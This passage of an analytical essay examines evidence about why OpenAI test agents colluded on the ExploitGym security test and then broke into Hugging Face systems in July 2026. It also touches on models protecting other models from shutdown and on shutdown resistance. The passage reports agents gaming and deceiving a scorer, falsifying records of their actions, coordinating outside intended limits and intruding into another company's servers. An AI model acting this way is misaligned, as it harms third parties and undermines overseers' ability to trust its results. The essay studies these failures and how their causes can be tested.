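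Google DeepMind's researchers also started from what a model had written, but their explanation held up when they tested it. One reason may be that Gemini wrote its reasoning before acting, while the OpenAI models were answering a question about a past act. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the act, since the model reads its own earlier text as it produces each new token. But it can also leave out an influence or mention one that made no difference. In both investigations, the written reasons were most useful as a source of explanations to test, and the researchers decided between those explanations by changing the situation.

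University of California researchers found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, but did not settle on a motive (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behaviour, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, if the cause is an aversion to harming agents, the behaviour should weaken when the shutdown would affect only an ordinary program.

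### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI's first account, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

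A later report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gave a different main motive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

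The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. The test's developers estimate that the task is impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to prevent this. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

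The agents didn't think submitting the flags would be enough. They believed that the scorer, the program that grades the test, would also check how they had obtained the flags and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. But a LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does include this check, so the belief was reasonable.

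About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The order of events supports this, since agents that could already produce the flags had less to gain from stealing answers.

### What the hundred transcripts show

The direct evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts and list every reason each agent gave for joining.

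| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive, which was information about the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. Wijk and colleagues caution that the two were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. The first account of the motive was more incomplete than wrong, since 89 of the agents also mentioned solutions or records of other attempts.

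The agents gave 3.7 reasons each on average, so an agent might have joined even without its main reason. Removing a reason that appears in 97 of 100 transcripts might therefore have prevented far fewer than 97% of the attacks.

The 100 agents were about a seventh of those that took part and were not a random sample. Agents that joined in the busiest hour arrived after others had shown that the attack could work, and the agents that started it may have had other aims. The first agent to suggest looking for Hugging Face credentials, for instance, was trying to get a dataset of recorded attempts at a similar test. If the sample had been random and the labels correct, three exceptions in 100 would put the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions among all participating agents at about 8%. But the agents also read one another's messages, so many may have picked up the same reason from the same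 few posts.

The investigators estimate that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Many transcripts have gaps, so together they record a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The investigators do not claim similar coverage for their analysis of motives, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

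### Motive, opportunity and impossible tasks

The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't explain when they attacked. Most activity on the message board probably consisted of efforts to fool the scorer from the evening of 9 July, more than a day before the attack began. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The motive was already common when this opportunity arose. A developer who knew only the motive could not have predicted the attack, since until then it had led mainly to other kinds of cheating.

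There is also no comparison with the few agents that did not take part, at least one of which declined because it judged the activity malicious. If these agents were just as interested in the scorer, the motive wouldn't distinguish them from the agents that attacked.

Some evidence about the cause doesn't depend on the agents' own accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. A task in that group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task outside it. This strongly suggests that very hard or impossible tasks led agents to use the board. But having such a task can't have been sufficient. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread the tasks evenly among them, several thousand must have had one of the hardest, yet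 only about 1,200 used the board.

Ambiguous instructions, which explain much of the resistance to shutdown, don't seem to explain this attack. The instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Grading seems to have played a more similar role in the two cases. The commenter on Palisade's post thought that models were acting for an imagined grader, and the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist. But "the agent was trying to pass" would fit almost any failure on a graded task, so the similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause until one change prevents both kinds of failure.

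The agents' behaviour also suggests that a desire to help other agents may have motivated them more than their stated reasons indicate. Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping other agents when they joined the attack. Yet agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour even if the agents had no special concern for one another.

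### How much weight the agents' reasoning can bear

Some evidence suggests the agents wrote their reasoning candidly. At least 20% showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so the agents had not learned to expect a grader to read it. An agent that reasons candidly can still be mistaken about why it acted, but its stated motive is less likely to have been made up for a reader.

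A bigger weakness is how that reasoning was read. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent being studied. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies by the model but say they might have missed them. A different developer's model could label the same 100 transcripts, and people could label a random sample of them, to show how far the counts depend on the reader.

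Even perfect labels would establish only what the agents wrote. The investigators couldn't change the suspected cause, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model, and according to the company its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, so part of the explanation can still be tested. Researchers could give copies of it impossible tasks in a sealed simulation, truthfully tell half of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and compare how many in each half attack a simulated outside company. Similar numbers would suggest that the wish to fool the scorer didn't lead the agents to attack, even though they wrote about it.
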